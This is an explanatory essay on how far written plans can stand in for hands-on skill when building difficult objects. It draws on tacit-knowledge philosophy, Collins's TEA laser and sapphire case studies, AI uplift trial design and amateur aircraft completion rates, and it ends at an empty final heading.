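# How far written plans carry difficult and dangerous builds without hands-on skill

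## Written plans, tacit skill and uplift

A written plan is a set of instructions or drawings, such as a recipe, a boat design or a laboratory protocol, meant to let someone other than its author produce a working result. People have long sold and swapped such plans, and AI models now write long, confident and technically detailed ones on request. If an AI can write a complete plan for something difficult, how much does that help an unskilled person make it?

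How far a written plan can replace hands-on skill matters most when the object is dangerous, because AI developers and governments have to judge whether a model makes real-world harm more likely. An expert can read a plan in an afternoon, but finding out whether a beginner can carry it out takes a workshop, materials, and weeks or months of work. The easiest evidence to gather about AI therefore comes from written tests, in which someone scores answers or plans and nobody does any physical work. How well those scores predict whether someone can build the object depends on how much of the necessary skill can be written down.

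### Knowledge that stays off the page

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that somebody has put into words, numbers or drawings. Tacit knowledge is know-how that nobody has put into words, or that nobody can. People usually learn it through practice or from someone who already has it. The idea goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose book *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell".

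Riding a bicycle was one of his standard cases. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), Polanyi wrote out the rule that keeps a cyclist upright. A rider who is tipping over by an angle α at speed v has to steer towards the side of the fall, along a curve whose radius r satisfies

r ∝ v²/α

To stay balanced, a cyclist must steer along a curve that is four times as wide at twice the speed and half as wide at twice the tilt. Most cyclists have never seen this rule, and a learner who memorises it will still fall off because, although the rule is complete, they cannot use it.

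Polanyi also imagined someone who has never seen a car and learns a driving manual by heart. This person must first match the illustrations to the actual parts, then sit at the wheel and try the operations. He finds out what the sentences meant only by trying them. The manual helps him get started, but Polanyi had argued in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that every instruction leaves out something the teacher cannot tell, which the learner has to discover by his own effort.

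Tacit skill is partly manual, but much of what Polanyi had in mind was recognition. A medical student can know the textbook symptoms of a disease and be unable to use them until he has practised at the bedside. A builder has the same problem whenever he has to decide whether a joint looks right.

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew a related distinction between knowing *that* something is the case and knowing *how* to do something. In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), he imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid one every rule and maxim he can think of. The stupid player memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but he still plays stupidly because he does not see which maxim fits the position on the board or how to apply it. A further maxim about when to use the others would not solve the problem, because he would also have to know how to apply that one, and so on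 without end. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle made the same point about planning, observing that people can plan shrewdly and perform stupidly.

He saw some use in instructions, and granted that a surgeon has to learn a great many medical truths and that nobody can follow a lesson without understanding it. But he claimed that the surgeon must also acquire aptitudes by practice, and that learning the truths does not by itself produce those aptitudes.

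Philosophers have disputed Ryle's distinction for the past two decades or so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives a standard test case. An instructor points at a swimmer and tells you, truly, that this is a way in which you could swim too. You now know a fact about how to swim, but you may still drown if someone throws you in the pool. "Intellectualists", who hold that know-how is a kind of factual knowledge, mostly reply that you have the fact but do not grasp it in a practical way. Critics answer that "grasping it in a practical way" is just know-how under another name. The dispute matters little for judging plans, because both sides agree that you can know the fact and still be unable to swim.

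Carlotta Pavese's intellectualist proposal is useful regardless. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises her view, the practical grasp of a task is like a computer program, which breaks the task down into operations that the machine can already execute. By the same reasoning, a plan is complete only for a reader who can already do every step in it. For example, "Weld the bracket to the frame" is a complete instruction for a welder but almost useless to someone who can't weld.

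### Three reasons why nobody wrote it down

"Tacit knowledge" refers to several different things, and the differences matter here because an AI might be able to convey some of them by writing more and better text. The most useful classification comes from the sociologist Harry Collins, who came to the subject by studying how physicists learned to build a new kind of laser. His *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) divides tacit knowledge into three kinds.

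*Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe if someone made the effort. For example, someone might write down a family recipe without mentioning that her oven runs hot. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins says this knowledge is tacit for no deeper reason than that someone is keeping a secret or does not realise what the other person needs to hear.

*Somatic* tacit knowledge sits in the body. Balancing on a bicycle is the usual example.

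*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and individuals draw on it by living in that community. Collins's example is the rules of a language. A fluent speaker knows without a list which remarks would be out of place at a funeral. Cycling uses both somatic and collective knowledge, because staying upright is a bodily skill, while riding among other people in traffic depends on shared habits and expectations.

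Most real skills mix these kinds of knowledge, and Collins adds that the kinds feel alike to someone who lacks them. A builder who gets stuck while following a plan therefore usually cannot tell whether he needs one more sentence of instruction, many more attempts, or a few years in the trade.

A better text could most obviously supply relational knowledge, and an AI might be a real help here. It has no trade secrets of its own to guard and no page limit, and it can answer follow-up questions if the reader knows what to ask. However, Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, pointed out that an experimenter may do something in a certain way without realising that it matters, and a visitor may pick up the habit without either of them noticing. As a science matures, people often work out why such habits matter and write them down. Until then, an AI trained on documents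 would have to derive them from theory or find them by luck.

Collins counts somatic knowledge among the things that people could in principle make explicit. The bicycle rule suggests he is right, since it states the skill in one line, but it doesn't help the rider. An explicit account of a bodily skill does allow someone to build a machine, a jig or a pre-made component that does the difficult part of the work. In Collins's account, this is one of the ways difficult procedures become routine. Text about somatic skill can therefore help a person who has the right equipment or the time to practise with the text at hand, but it is of little use to a person with neither.

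Collins thought that collective knowledge could not be made explicit in the foreseeable future. In his example of a master baker, a machine can take over much of the work but cannot judge how much variation in a loaf is acceptable. His other example, fluency in a language, has aged less well. AI models now write fluent, idiomatic language, which they learned largely from text, so a machine can learn at least some of what a community knows from its writings. It's less clear that this extends to workshop judgement. People write constantly about how to speak but very little about how to tell a sound weld from one that will later crack, and those who know best have usually learned by looking at welds with someone who already knew.

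### Five outcomes under one word

"It worked" and "the AI can do it" can refer to quite different achievements. Take a hobbyist building an aeroplane from drawings:

- **A plausible plan.** An engineer reads the drawings and finds no fatal mistake.
- **A finished object.** A complete aeroplane stands in the hangar.
- **An object that works once.** It takes off and lands.
- **An object that works reliably.** It does so again on the hundredth flight, in different weather.
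- **An object that is safe for its maker.** The builder gets through the building and the flying unhurt.

A plausible plan is the easiest part of a build to produce and check, which is why so much discussion of AI capability stops at the plan. Turning a plan into a finished object also takes skill, money, space and stamina, which a document can't provide.

The gap between working once and working reliably is easier to overlook. In Ryle's example, a soldier hits the bull's-eye, and one shot is not enough to tell whether he was skilled or lucky. If he has the skill, he can hit the mark or come near it again when the wind rises and the target moves, and after a miss his next shots will probably move back towards the centre. To judge his skill, observers need his other shots, his past record, even the advice he gives to the man beside him. Similarly, one successful build from a plan does not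 show whether the builder could do it again.

Safety for the maker does not fit neatly at the top of this list, because a machine can work reliably for years and then injure its owner, and a builder can get hurt long before the machine is ready to run. Which outcomes matter also depends on what the builder wants. A hobby pilot needs all of them, but someone who means to do harm might settle for an object that works once, and might accept far more personal danger than a kit manufacturer could expose its customers to. Evidence that amateurs rarely achieve reliable and safe results is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, and less reassuring than evidence that they rarely finish at all.

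### Uplift, and what it is measured against

Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of success with AI, compared with the same person using the other resources available. Let p₁ be the success rate with AI and p₀ the baseline rate without it, usually with ordinary internet access. Then p₁ − p₀ is the uplift in percentage points, and p₁/p₀ is the risk ratio, where 1 means no difference. It helps to have both because a higher risk ratio can accompany a smaller gain. With invented numbers, a rise from 2 successes in 100 to 4 is a risk ratio of 2 and a gain of 2 points, while a rise from 60 to 80 is a risk ratio of about 1.3 and a gain of 20 points.

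*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several organisations that use the word differently. RAND, a research organisation, counts any increase in human performance from access to AI as uplift. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, ties uplift studies to bad actors and real-world harmful tasks. OpenAI seldom uses the term, and has applied it to the improvement of one model version over another, which involves no human performance. The word also implies improvement, but the actual effect of giving someone an AI can be zero or negative. For example, a confident plan that contains a mistake can leave a person worse off than a library book would have.

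A beginner can attempt a build for the first time only once, so trials randomly assign people to a group with AI or a group without it and compare the two success rates. Setting up the group without AI is difficult. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI safety tests in chemistry and biology, lists several of the problems. Search engines now have AI built in, so participants who are meant to have only the internet still get some AI. Participants can also ask a chatbot at home. If the AI helps at all, both of these reduce the measured uplift. How well the organisers motivate participants may also change performance dramatically.

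The right baseline also depends on the question. A study of whether AI has made a task easier should compare against people without AI. If the question is whether releasing a new model would make the task easier, the fair comparison is a person who already has last year's models, and the uplift will usually be smaller. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that many developers' capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they promise extra safeguards, do not specify whether the human in the comparison already has AI.

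Uplift is the difference between people's success rates with and without AI, so the quality of a plan doesn't measure it directly. An AI might write an excellent plan that matches a manual on the first page of search results, and people would have done as well without it. The success rate without AI may also be high for other reasons. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) found that volunteers without AI got through most of the test task. Or the plan may be new and correct, but the reader may fail at a step that no written instructions could have got them through. In each case, the plan scores high on a written test but the uplift is close to zero. A written test can also underestimate uplift, because a model that writes a mediocre plan but helps someone recover from mistakes might raise the success rate by more than its score suggests.

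A good plan still has some value because it removes one possible obstacle. Ryle thought that rules and technical canons help only the half-trained. If the same is true of AI-written plans, complete beginners and experts who could have written the plan would gain little, and the largest uplift would go to people in between, such as serious hobbyists or students who left halfway through the course. Trials with only novices would miss this uplift.

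## What written instructions left out in two laboratory cases

Harry Collins spent years watching physicists try to copy one another's apparatus. They were professional researchers with equipped laboratories, yet they got stuck when they worked from documents alone. Two of his cases, one about a laser and one about a sapphire crystal, show what the documents left out.

### A laser that looked right

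In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power out of gas lasers by running them at higher pressure, but the electrical discharge that energises the gas tends to collapse into an arc as the pressure rises. Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced that it had avoided this by sending very short pulses across the laser instead of along it. The device became known as a TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure". The laboratory had had one working since 1968 but had kept it secret.

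Copying the TEA laser was a small project by the standards of physics. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. It was also easy to tell whether a copy worked. Collins (2010) recalled in *My Eureka Moment* that the beam of a working laser made concrete smoke.

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces how the technique for building TEA lasers reached Britain. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to: a government defence laboratory that he called Grimbledon, a second government laboratory and five university departments. He found them by snowball sampling, asking each laboratory who else was building a TEA laser. He interviewed the scientists at length and toured their laboratories, and later did the same at five North American laboratories involved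 in passing the technique to Britain.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or people who moved between the two. In four of the twelve transfers he mapped, someone had gone to work at another laboratory for a while.

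Collins heard about two failed attempts to learn to build the laser from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built one. Every laboratory that taught another had a working laser of its own.

Visits did not guarantee success either. Builders often went home, failed, and then went back or phoned with more questions. One group outside the seven built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work or explain why, and gave up. In *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (2018), an interview by Marcelo Fetz, Collins described "a very clean result": people with working lasers had spent time with others who had working lasers, and people whose lasers did not work had not. The 1974 paper supports the first half of that claim, but the second half is too simple, since some of the visitors also failed.

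### What the diagram did not show

The best-known missing detail, which Collins explained in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), is the length of a wire. The circuit diagram showed a capacitor, which stores electric charge, connected to the laser's top electrode. The capacitor was big and heavy, so anyone working from the diagram naturally stood it on the bench and ran a lead up to the electrode. That lead was so long that its inductance, which opposes sudden changes in current, kept the laser from working. People who had visited a working laboratory had seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode, and they copied it. In the early days they did not necessarily know why it mattered.

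*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of Collins, questions whether this counts as knowledge at all. If nobody knew that the length of the lead was important, then the short lead was just a by-product of copying. This is a fair complaint about the label, but it makes little difference to someone holding the diagram. They end up with a laser that doesn't work, and the author of the diagram can't tell them why. (A good photograph might have helped them more than another page of text.)

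Instructions can also fail by demanding too much, as they did for the electrodes. The laboratory that supplied the design gave out equations for their curved shape and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make, and Collins put the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both worked well. The unsuccessful laboratory needed someone to tell it how precise the machining had to be.

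More careful writing would still have left gaps in the instructions, because the experts did not fully understand the device themselves. One developer told Collins that he had four conflicting theories of how the improved version worked. Another scientist said laboratories rarely demonstrated their big lasers because the lasers worked perhaps one day in five.

However, the experts also withheld information. A member of the Canadian laboratory said a published article was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". British university groups worried that larger laboratories would take their ideas and get ahead. Some of them answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, which kept information from visitors who didn't know what to ask.

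The case is harder to interpret than its reputation suggests. Some of the missing knowledge was tacit because nobody had recognised it, and some was missing because people had decided not to share it. Collins's own accounts of the papers also differ. In 1974 he wrote that the publications seemed to have contained no significant information, and that the early ones were little more than claims to have got there first. In 2021 he told Physics Today that the journals had very good information about how to build the laser. Both could be true of different years, since the literature grew quickly. But if most of the failed attempts relied on the early papers, they mainly show that bad instructions don't work, a much less interesting finding. Fetz and Collins record that Collins had already written the study up when a referee suggested the tacit-knowledge label, and that he had never heard of the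 idea before.

Secrecy was not a factor in a later case. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* recounts, from Collins's later work, how a scientist who had already built one working TEA laser set out to build a second like it. The scientist had explicit instructions and personal experience of the first machine, but even this limited job proved surprisingly difficult. The most likely reason is that the scientist did not know which features of the first laser had made it work. This is only one builder and one laser, but it suggests that someone can have the skill to make a thing once and still be unable to write a reliable plan for it, even for their own use.

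### Ringing sapphire

The second case began in Moscow. A crystal rings when something sets it vibrating, and physicists describe how slowly the ringing fades with a number called the quality factor, or Q. If the crystal vibrates f times a second, and the size of the vibration shrinks to about 37% of its starting value in τ seconds, then

Q = πfτ

For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University led by Vladimir Braginsky had reported Qs of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. The crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second, and at that Q the vibration takes about 53 minutes to shrink to 37% of its initial amplitude. Laboratories in the United States, Australia and Scotland tried to match this, but until 1999 none got above about 50 million, which corresponds to just under seven minutes. The next gravitational wave detectors needed mirrors with a very high Q, and sapphire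 looked like the best material available.

To measure the crystal's Q, the experimenter hangs it in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing and watches the vibration die away. The crystal also loses energy to the thread, the clamp that holds the thread and any air left in the chamber. The skill lies in getting rid of these losses, which make the Q look lower than it really is.

Collins followed a Glasgow University group that was trying to catch up. In the summer of 1998, after a series of failures, some of its members spent a week in Moscow. Shortly afterwards a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left behind a piece of sapphire, which the Glasgow team tested for three weeks with 20 different suspensions without getting a Q above about 20 million. When they emailed him, he checked the Moscow notebooks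 and found that this crystal was not as good as he had said.

That might have ended the collaboration, but the Glasgow team had watched Checkhov work and still trusted him. He returned in the summer of 1999 with another crystal, and after 90 hours in the laboratory in one week, the team measured a Q of over 100 million, the first time anyone in the West had done so. They got a similar result with American-grown sapphire, so the high Q did not depend on using Russian crystals. One of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. The figure Collins gives is still well short of Moscow's best, so the West had confirmed that sapphire could ring for a very long time but had not necessarily matched the record.

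Some of Checkhov's technique was easy to describe once people had seen it. For example, he hung his crystals on very short threads. The Glasgow group had used longer ones, similar to those planned for the full-size detectors, but a longer thread is more likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. The Moscow group's book included a drawing of a crystal on such a short thread, but Collins points out that a reader could easily take the drawing as schematic. The TEA laser builders had made much the same mistake with the length of their lead. In both cases the diagram correctly showed which parts to connect, but the reader had no reason to think that the length of the connection mattered.

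Checkhov also worked faster. The Glasgow group had been pumping air out of the chamber for about two and a half hours before each measurement. He roughly halved this for exploratory runs by accepting a poorer vacuum, so he could do many more of them. The group's leader said that the main thing they learned was patience. They used to be tempted to accept a Q if several runs in a morning gave the same value, whereas Checkhov would keep making tiny changes for days before he believed a number.

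The Russians' book correctly stated that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal, but it did not say how much fat to use. Too little fat makes the thread stick and slip, and too much makes the crystal wobble. Checkhov demonstrated two ways to get the amount right. In the first, he greased a thick thread with lard, wiped most of it off and hung the crystal from the thread, which left a faint ring of grease on the crystal. He then rehung the crystal on a fine silk thread that sat in the ring. In the second, he ran the silk thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear to pick up grease. The Glasgow group adopted the ear method and found that only some people had the right kind of skin, so they began to record in their notebooks whose grease was on which thread. On one run that Collins watched, the Q came out a little low. The experimenter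 attributed this to slightly too little grease, judging by the look of the ring.

### Five reasons why knowledge fails to pass

Collins used the sapphire case to list five kinds of knowledge that people can pass on during a visit but might not convey in a paper. The list predates his division of tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds, and it describes laboratory work more closely.

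*Concealed* knowledge consists of tricks that experts keep to themselves or that journals have no room to print. The TEA laser scientists who answered questions but volunteered nothing concealed knowledge in the first way.

With *mismatched salience*, the two sides pay attention to different things, and the learner doesn't know what to ask. The Glasgow group had a sensible reason for using long threads, so it had little cause to ask Moscow about them.

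*Ostensive* knowledge is what someone can pass on by pointing, demonstrating or letting the learner feel, when words and pictures fail. Examples are how much grease to use and how much care to take with the clamp. The Russians had described the clamp's importance, but no exact language exists for that degree of care, and the Glasgow group learned it by watching.

*Unrecognised* knowledge consists of habits that nobody knows are important, like the short lead that some TEA laser builders copied. In an earlier version of the paper, Collins gave the example of Stradivari's varnish. Stradivari passed on its important properties to his apprentices, but Collins wrote in 2000 that people had only just recognised them.

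Finally, *uncognised* knowledge covers things that people do without knowing how, such as speaking their own language. Collins saw no sign that this kind had passed between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared what he called the language of science. A person from outside the field would lack the physicists' years of shared training, and so would have more to pick up than they did.

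A longer and more candid document would supply most concealed knowledge. It might also correct much of the mismatched salience, if the writer had watched enough readers go wrong. Ostensive knowledge requires a demonstration, or enough attempts for the learner to find the right amount alone.

Collins also proposed that scientists could easily improve written reports by saying how hard the work had been. In his made-up example, a laboratory needed about 17 months and 165 runs for its first success and now needs around seven runs for a new sample. A reader with those numbers would know not to give up after ten failures. One physicist told him that a helium-neon laser took so much patience to line up that nobody would believe it could work unless they already knew it could. The Glasgow group kept going through a winter of bad results largely because it had come to trust the people in Moscow.

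### How much two cases can prove

Neither study was a controlled experiment. A better test would give the same document to many laboratories and randomly choose which ones also got a visit. In Collins's cases, the laboratories arranged their own contacts, and a well-connected laboratory may have been better in other ways too.

Snowball sampling, in which builders name other builders, also tends to find people who know each other and miss anyone working alone from the journals, who is the person that matters here. Collins therefore looked for isolated builders by sending a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checking research grant applications and searching for papers that cited the original work. These searches found three, four and one laboratory respectively, all of which he already knew about. That is only partly reassuring, because each search missed at least three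 of the seven known laboratories. If an isolated builder was as likely to be found as the known ones, and the searches were independent, the probability that all three missed that builder was 4/7 × 3/7 × 6/7, or about one in five.

The number of failed attempts is also small and unclear, since Collins wrote only that there were "several". If there were five, and the true success rate from documents alone were as high as 45%, all five would still fail about one time in twenty. The study is therefore strong evidence that written sources were unreliable, but weak evidence that they could never be enough. Collins did not make the stronger claim. He granted that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything, and noted that Grimbledon and a French laboratory had been no more than six months behind the Canadians with the improved version.

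Errors in the original results can't explain the failures, since other laboratories eventually reproduced both the laser and the high Q. Poor equipment explains a little. The Glasgow team lost three weeks to a mediocre crystal. But the TEA laser needed only what any laser laboratory would have, and Collins recalled that some of the failed lasers had been built from the published circuit diagram with the manufacturers' own part numbers. The evidence can't rule out missing detail as an explanation, especially for the early TEA laser papers.

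The lost three weeks suggest that how well people can work from instructions also depends on whether they can tell what went wrong. A TEA laser builder knew at once that the laser did not work, but the Glasgow team had a measurement that was too low and could not tell whether the crystal, the thread or their own work was at fault. In some fields, people can disagree even about whether an attempt succeeded. *Replication after Collins* (2025), an ethnography of replication in psychology, describes researchers who have to work out what should count as the same experiment and the same result.

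The most useful counterexample is another laser. On 8 July 1960 the *New York Times* reported that Theodore Maiman of Hughes Research Laboratories had built the first one, using a ruby crystal. The story came with a photograph of a ruby rod inside a large coiled flash lamp, but there was no scientific paper. Nelson, Collins and Kaiser (2010) recall in *Bell Labs and the ruby laser* that a Bell Labs physicist ordered a lamp of that kind because of the picture. (This Collins is a physicist, not the sociologist.) The picture was misleading, because Maiman had used a stubby ruby in a smaller lamp, but Bell Labs still had a working ruby laser by 1 August. Nobody had visited Hughes, and the Bell scientists say they could never have reproduced Maiman's results from his first papers, one of which gave the shape of the ruby only as "of 1-cm. dimensions". Optica, the optics society, credits a small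 company called Technical Research Group as the first outsiders to replicate Maiman's laser.

So experts can sometimes manage with much less than a written plan, but the Bell Labs team already had relevant knowledge and experience. Arthur Schawlow, who had co-written the 1958 paper on the principles of laser design, worked there, and so did several people who had already studied ruby. When the first firing of the lamp shredded a silver coating, the team had a replacement design ready within days. The ruby laser also tolerated some imprecision. A technician ground the ends of the rod with a hand-held jig because the expert and his machine were busy, and the result was good enough. The team mainly learned from the newspaper that ruby worked, and it could supply the rest. Almost no other reader could have used the article to build a laser.

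### From black art to catalogue item

One of the TEA laser's developers compared getting it to work to the "black art" of building radar transmitters. By the time Collins published in 1974, two or three firms were selling TEA lasers, so a buyer did not need the skill that builders had lacked three years earlier. One British laboratory had bought one after failing to build its own. The manufacturers had more than documents to work from, because the Canadian laboratories gave the firms that licensed their designs continuing advice as well as engineers' drawings.

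Written instructions also improved. One recent article was a far better plan than the 1970 papers. Collins described it as unusually detailed, with scale drawings, photographs, part numbers and even instructions for making a tool to do the difficult machining. An American university laboratory decided to build from it. Even so, its members first telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct. After the call, they changed the material of the electrodes and decided to have someone else machine them. Collins did not yet know how the attempt had turned out.

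Later sources suggest that getting a TEA laser to fire was no longer the main worry. Maggs (1976), in *A high stability TEA CO2 laser system*, set out to address the practical drawbacks that users faced in 1974, including pulses that varied from one to the next, electrical noise and a low firing rate, which are all problems with lasers that already work. Hobbyists eventually built related lasers at home. Goldwasser's *Photos of Home-Built Nitrogen Lasers* shows one amateur's TEA laser, but it uses nitrogen instead of carbon dioxide, so it is not a copy of the laser that Collins studied. A gallery of finished lasers also can't show how many people tried and gave up.

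In the sapphire case, too, progress was quick once people met. No Western group had matched Moscow's results for about 20 years, but the Glasgow group did so about a year after its first visit. The 20 years are a poor measure of how hard the skill was to learn, since for much of that time the Cold War kept the two sides apart and some Western scientists doubted the Russian numbers. Collins attributed only part of the delay to tacit knowledge. He also mentioned that an Australian group reported an independent replication in July 1999, using tungsten wire instead of silk. If it was independent, the measurement could be learned without a visit from Checkhov.

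Better science and ready-made equipment help make a difficult procedure routine. Collins added that people also talk to each other until the hidden details become obvious, and that a skill nobody can describe may spread from person to person until most of the field has it. Ready-made equipment did much to make the TEA laser routine, but this also took a market, competing laboratories and people willing to phone each other. If only a few people practise a technique and they are not free to discuss it, it could stay as difficult as the TEA laser was in 1971 for much longer than the laser did.

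## How many amateur aircraft get finished, and what kits change

Collins's laser builders were professional physicists copying something new. Hobbyists who build aeroplanes have an older technology and far better instructions, and there are many of them. The United States had nearly 33,000 amateur-built aircraft by the time the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents, published *The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2012). That total counts only finished aircraft, so it doesn't show how many people tried and gave up.

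### From drawings to a registered aircraft

Most hobbyists start from a kit of partly made components. Others buy plans and make the parts from raw materials, and a few design the whole aircraft themselves. The Experimental Aircraft Association (EAA), the main US club for builders, surveyed owners and builders in 2011. Of those who had built or were building an aircraft, 77% had used a kit, 20% published plans and 3% their own design.

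A US builder needs no permission to begin. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Certification and Operation of Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2009) recommends talking to a local FAA office first and registering the aircraft 60 to 120 days before finishing it. The work between those two steps usually takes several years and can happen without the government knowing. When the aircraft is complete, an inspector examines it and the builder's records. If both are in order, the FAA issues an experimental certificate that limits how and where the owner may fly, and the flight-test period begins.

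The main legal condition, set out in the eCFR's *Issue of experimental airworthiness certificates*, is that amateurs made and assembled the "major portion" of the aircraft "solely for their own education or recreation". The FAA interprets this as more than half of the fabrication and assembly tasks, hence the nickname "51-percent rule". Engines, propellers, wheels, brakes and instruments don't count, and builders can buy them ready-made. They can also pay professionals to do all the painting, upholstery and electronics. If a factory has done 40% of the tasks in a kit, the builder may hire someone to do up to 9% more. The builder signs a notarised statement about who did the work and keeps a log and photographs as evidence.

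The rule is a poor measure of skill because the FAA counts tasks without weighting them by difficulty. A factory could do the hardest tasks and still leave the builder a majority made up of easy ones. FAA staff check whether a kit leaves enough work for the amateur, but not whether it makes an airworthy aircraft. A separate category for light-sport kits has no minimum share of work for the builder, and the owner only has to follow the manufacturer's assembly instructions.

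### Four years and 2,000 hours

The NTSB analysed the EAA survey and reported build times in an appendix. The median was four years among the 3,095 finishers who answered, although the halfway point in the NTSB's chart of the answers falls between three and four years. The median amount of work was 2,000 hours among the 1,648 who gave hours. Spread over four years, 2,000 hours is about ten hours a week.

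Aircraft built from plans took longer than kits. About 74% of the kit builders finished in under five years and 94% in under ten, compared with 55% and 81% of the plans builders. Kit builders also tended to need fewer hours, with 55% finishing in under 2,000, compared with 41% of plans builders.

These times come only from people who finished and then answered a voluntary survey, so they don't show that a beginner has an even chance of flying within four years. The finishers were also mostly experienced pilots. Their median age was 62, and they had been flying for a median of 33 years.

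Plans accounted for 19% of the finished aircraft in the survey but 27% of those still under construction. Longer build times could explain the whole difference, because slow projects make up a larger share of unfinished aircraft even if every builder eventually finishes. The figures therefore don't show whether plans builders fail more often.

### A quarter, a half or three quarters

Estimates of the completion rate vary widely. In *The Top Five Project Killers*, Turner (2023) estimated that people abandon 20 to 30% of projects. Turner, an EAA columnist who visits members' projects to give advice, based the figure on conversations with long-established kit companies and other advisers. She called it "squishy" and said better data are hard to find because people who sell or abandon a project don't report it, and one buyer may take seven months to finish while another takes seven years.

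In 2013, MakerPlane, an open-source aircraft project, claimed a much gloomier figure. It said that people abandon up to three in four projects, or about 6,000 a year, Military & Aerospace Electronics reported. The 6,000 comes from assuming that the roughly 2,000 aircraft registered worldwide each year are the quarter that get finished, so it isn't separate evidence. It is unclear how MakerPlane arrived at the three-in-four figure.

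Builders have tried to work out the completion rate themselves, mostly for kits from Van's Aircraft, an Oregon company that made 43% of the kit-built aircraft in the EAA survey. In the 2012 forum thread *RV build success rate*, Daniel S., who was about to start a two-seat Van's RV-7, asked other owners about his odds of finishing. Guesses ran from 10% to 90%. Another member suggested calculating the rate from the kit numbers, which Van's assigns in order. Van's sells the tail kit first, and someone who had just bought one had number 4,023. The company listed 1,147 RV-7s as having flown.

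1,147 / 4,023 = 28.5%

Both numbers are probably about right, but the answer is not the chance that someone who starts an RV-7 will finish it.

### What is wrong with 28.5%

The calculation counts every project still under way as a failure, even a kit bought a month earlier. If Van's had sold RV-7 kits at a steady rate for ten years and every successful builder took four years to finish, only kits from the first six years could have flown by then. The completion rate among those kits would be 28.5% / 0.6, or 47.5%.

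That correction is too large, because sales had slowed and more of the kits were old. A later announcement from Van's, published in Kitplanes magazine, allows a better one. In November 2017 the 1,662nd RV-7 to fly was kit number 4,311. Its builder had taken three and a half years, so dividing 1,662 by his kit number instead of the newest one leaves out most of the kits that were too new to have been finished. The result, 38.6%, is still too low as a forecast, because some slower builders with older kits would have finished later.

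apirkle, in *RV-10 completion rate*, took a different approach for a larger Van's model and matched registered aircraft to their kit numbers. Dividing all known completions by the newest kit number gave 32%. Among the first 500 kits, which were by then about seven years old or more, at least 45% had flown, or perhaps 55% if the aircraft with missing numbers were spread in the same way as the rest.

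The forum's figures for the RV-6 may be the most informative. Van's stopped selling that model in 2001, so by 2012 every kit was more than a decade old and recent buyers couldn't have lowered the completion rate. Of about 6,000 kits sold, 2,461 had flown, or 41%. The sales figure is weak evidence, however, because it is one member's recollection of an old article.

Manufacturers' own counts are only somewhat better. Kerry Fores, who spent most of a 21-year career at the kit maker Sonex supporting builders, wrote in Kitplanes' *Beyond the Stats* that manufacturers' completion numbers have "always been suspect", and that the magazine had dropped them from its printed buyer's guide. Van's count of flying aircraft is probably too low, because the company relies on builders to report their first flights and admits that many don't. When apirkle later checked Brazil's register, he found 255 RV-10s,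 which would put the true total far above the 437 that Van's had listed.

Other published counts come from AOPA's *Van's Aircraft reaches 7,000 airplanes*, Air & Space Magazine's *How the RV-8 Became One of the Most Popular Kitplanes*, and a 2015 Kitplanes report on the RV-12.

| Van's aircraft | Year | Kits sold | Reported flown | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RV-7, using the newest kit number | 2012 | 4,023 | 1,147 | 28.5% |
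| RV-10, using the newest kit number | 2012 | 1,373 | 437 | 32% |
| All models | 2010 | over 20,000 | over 7,000 | about 35% |
| RV-7, using a kit that had just flown | 2017 | 4,311 | 1,662 | 39% |
| RV-8 | 2020 | 3,900 | 1,560 | 40% |
| RV-12, including 63 factory-built | 2015 | 1,000 | 407 | 41% |
| RV-6, after sales ended | 2012 | about 6,000 | 2,461 | 41% |

Probably about 40 to 55% of Van's tail kits end up in a flying aircraft, allowing for unreported flights and slow builders. Van's is the most successful kit company, so this is not an average for all kits. At the other end, fewer than 150 of the 3,000 BD-5 kits sold ever flew.

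Even a perfect count of tail kits would include people who were only trying out a build as well as committed builders. The tail costs a small fraction of what the whole aircraft does, and one forum member called it a "trial marriage". Some builders have also bought two. In *Total Kits Sold?* (TXFlyGuy, 2020), a discussion on the same forum, one member had replaced a second-hand tail because he didn't trust the workmanship, and another had left a good one unused after finding a more complete project to finish. If a quarter of RV-7 tail kits were trials or spares, the original 28.5% would rise to 38% before any correction for time. A contributor to that discussion said that wing kits, which cost much more, are the usual benchmark for how many aircraft people will eventually complete. Van's doesn't seem to publish wing-kit numbers.

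### Whose success?

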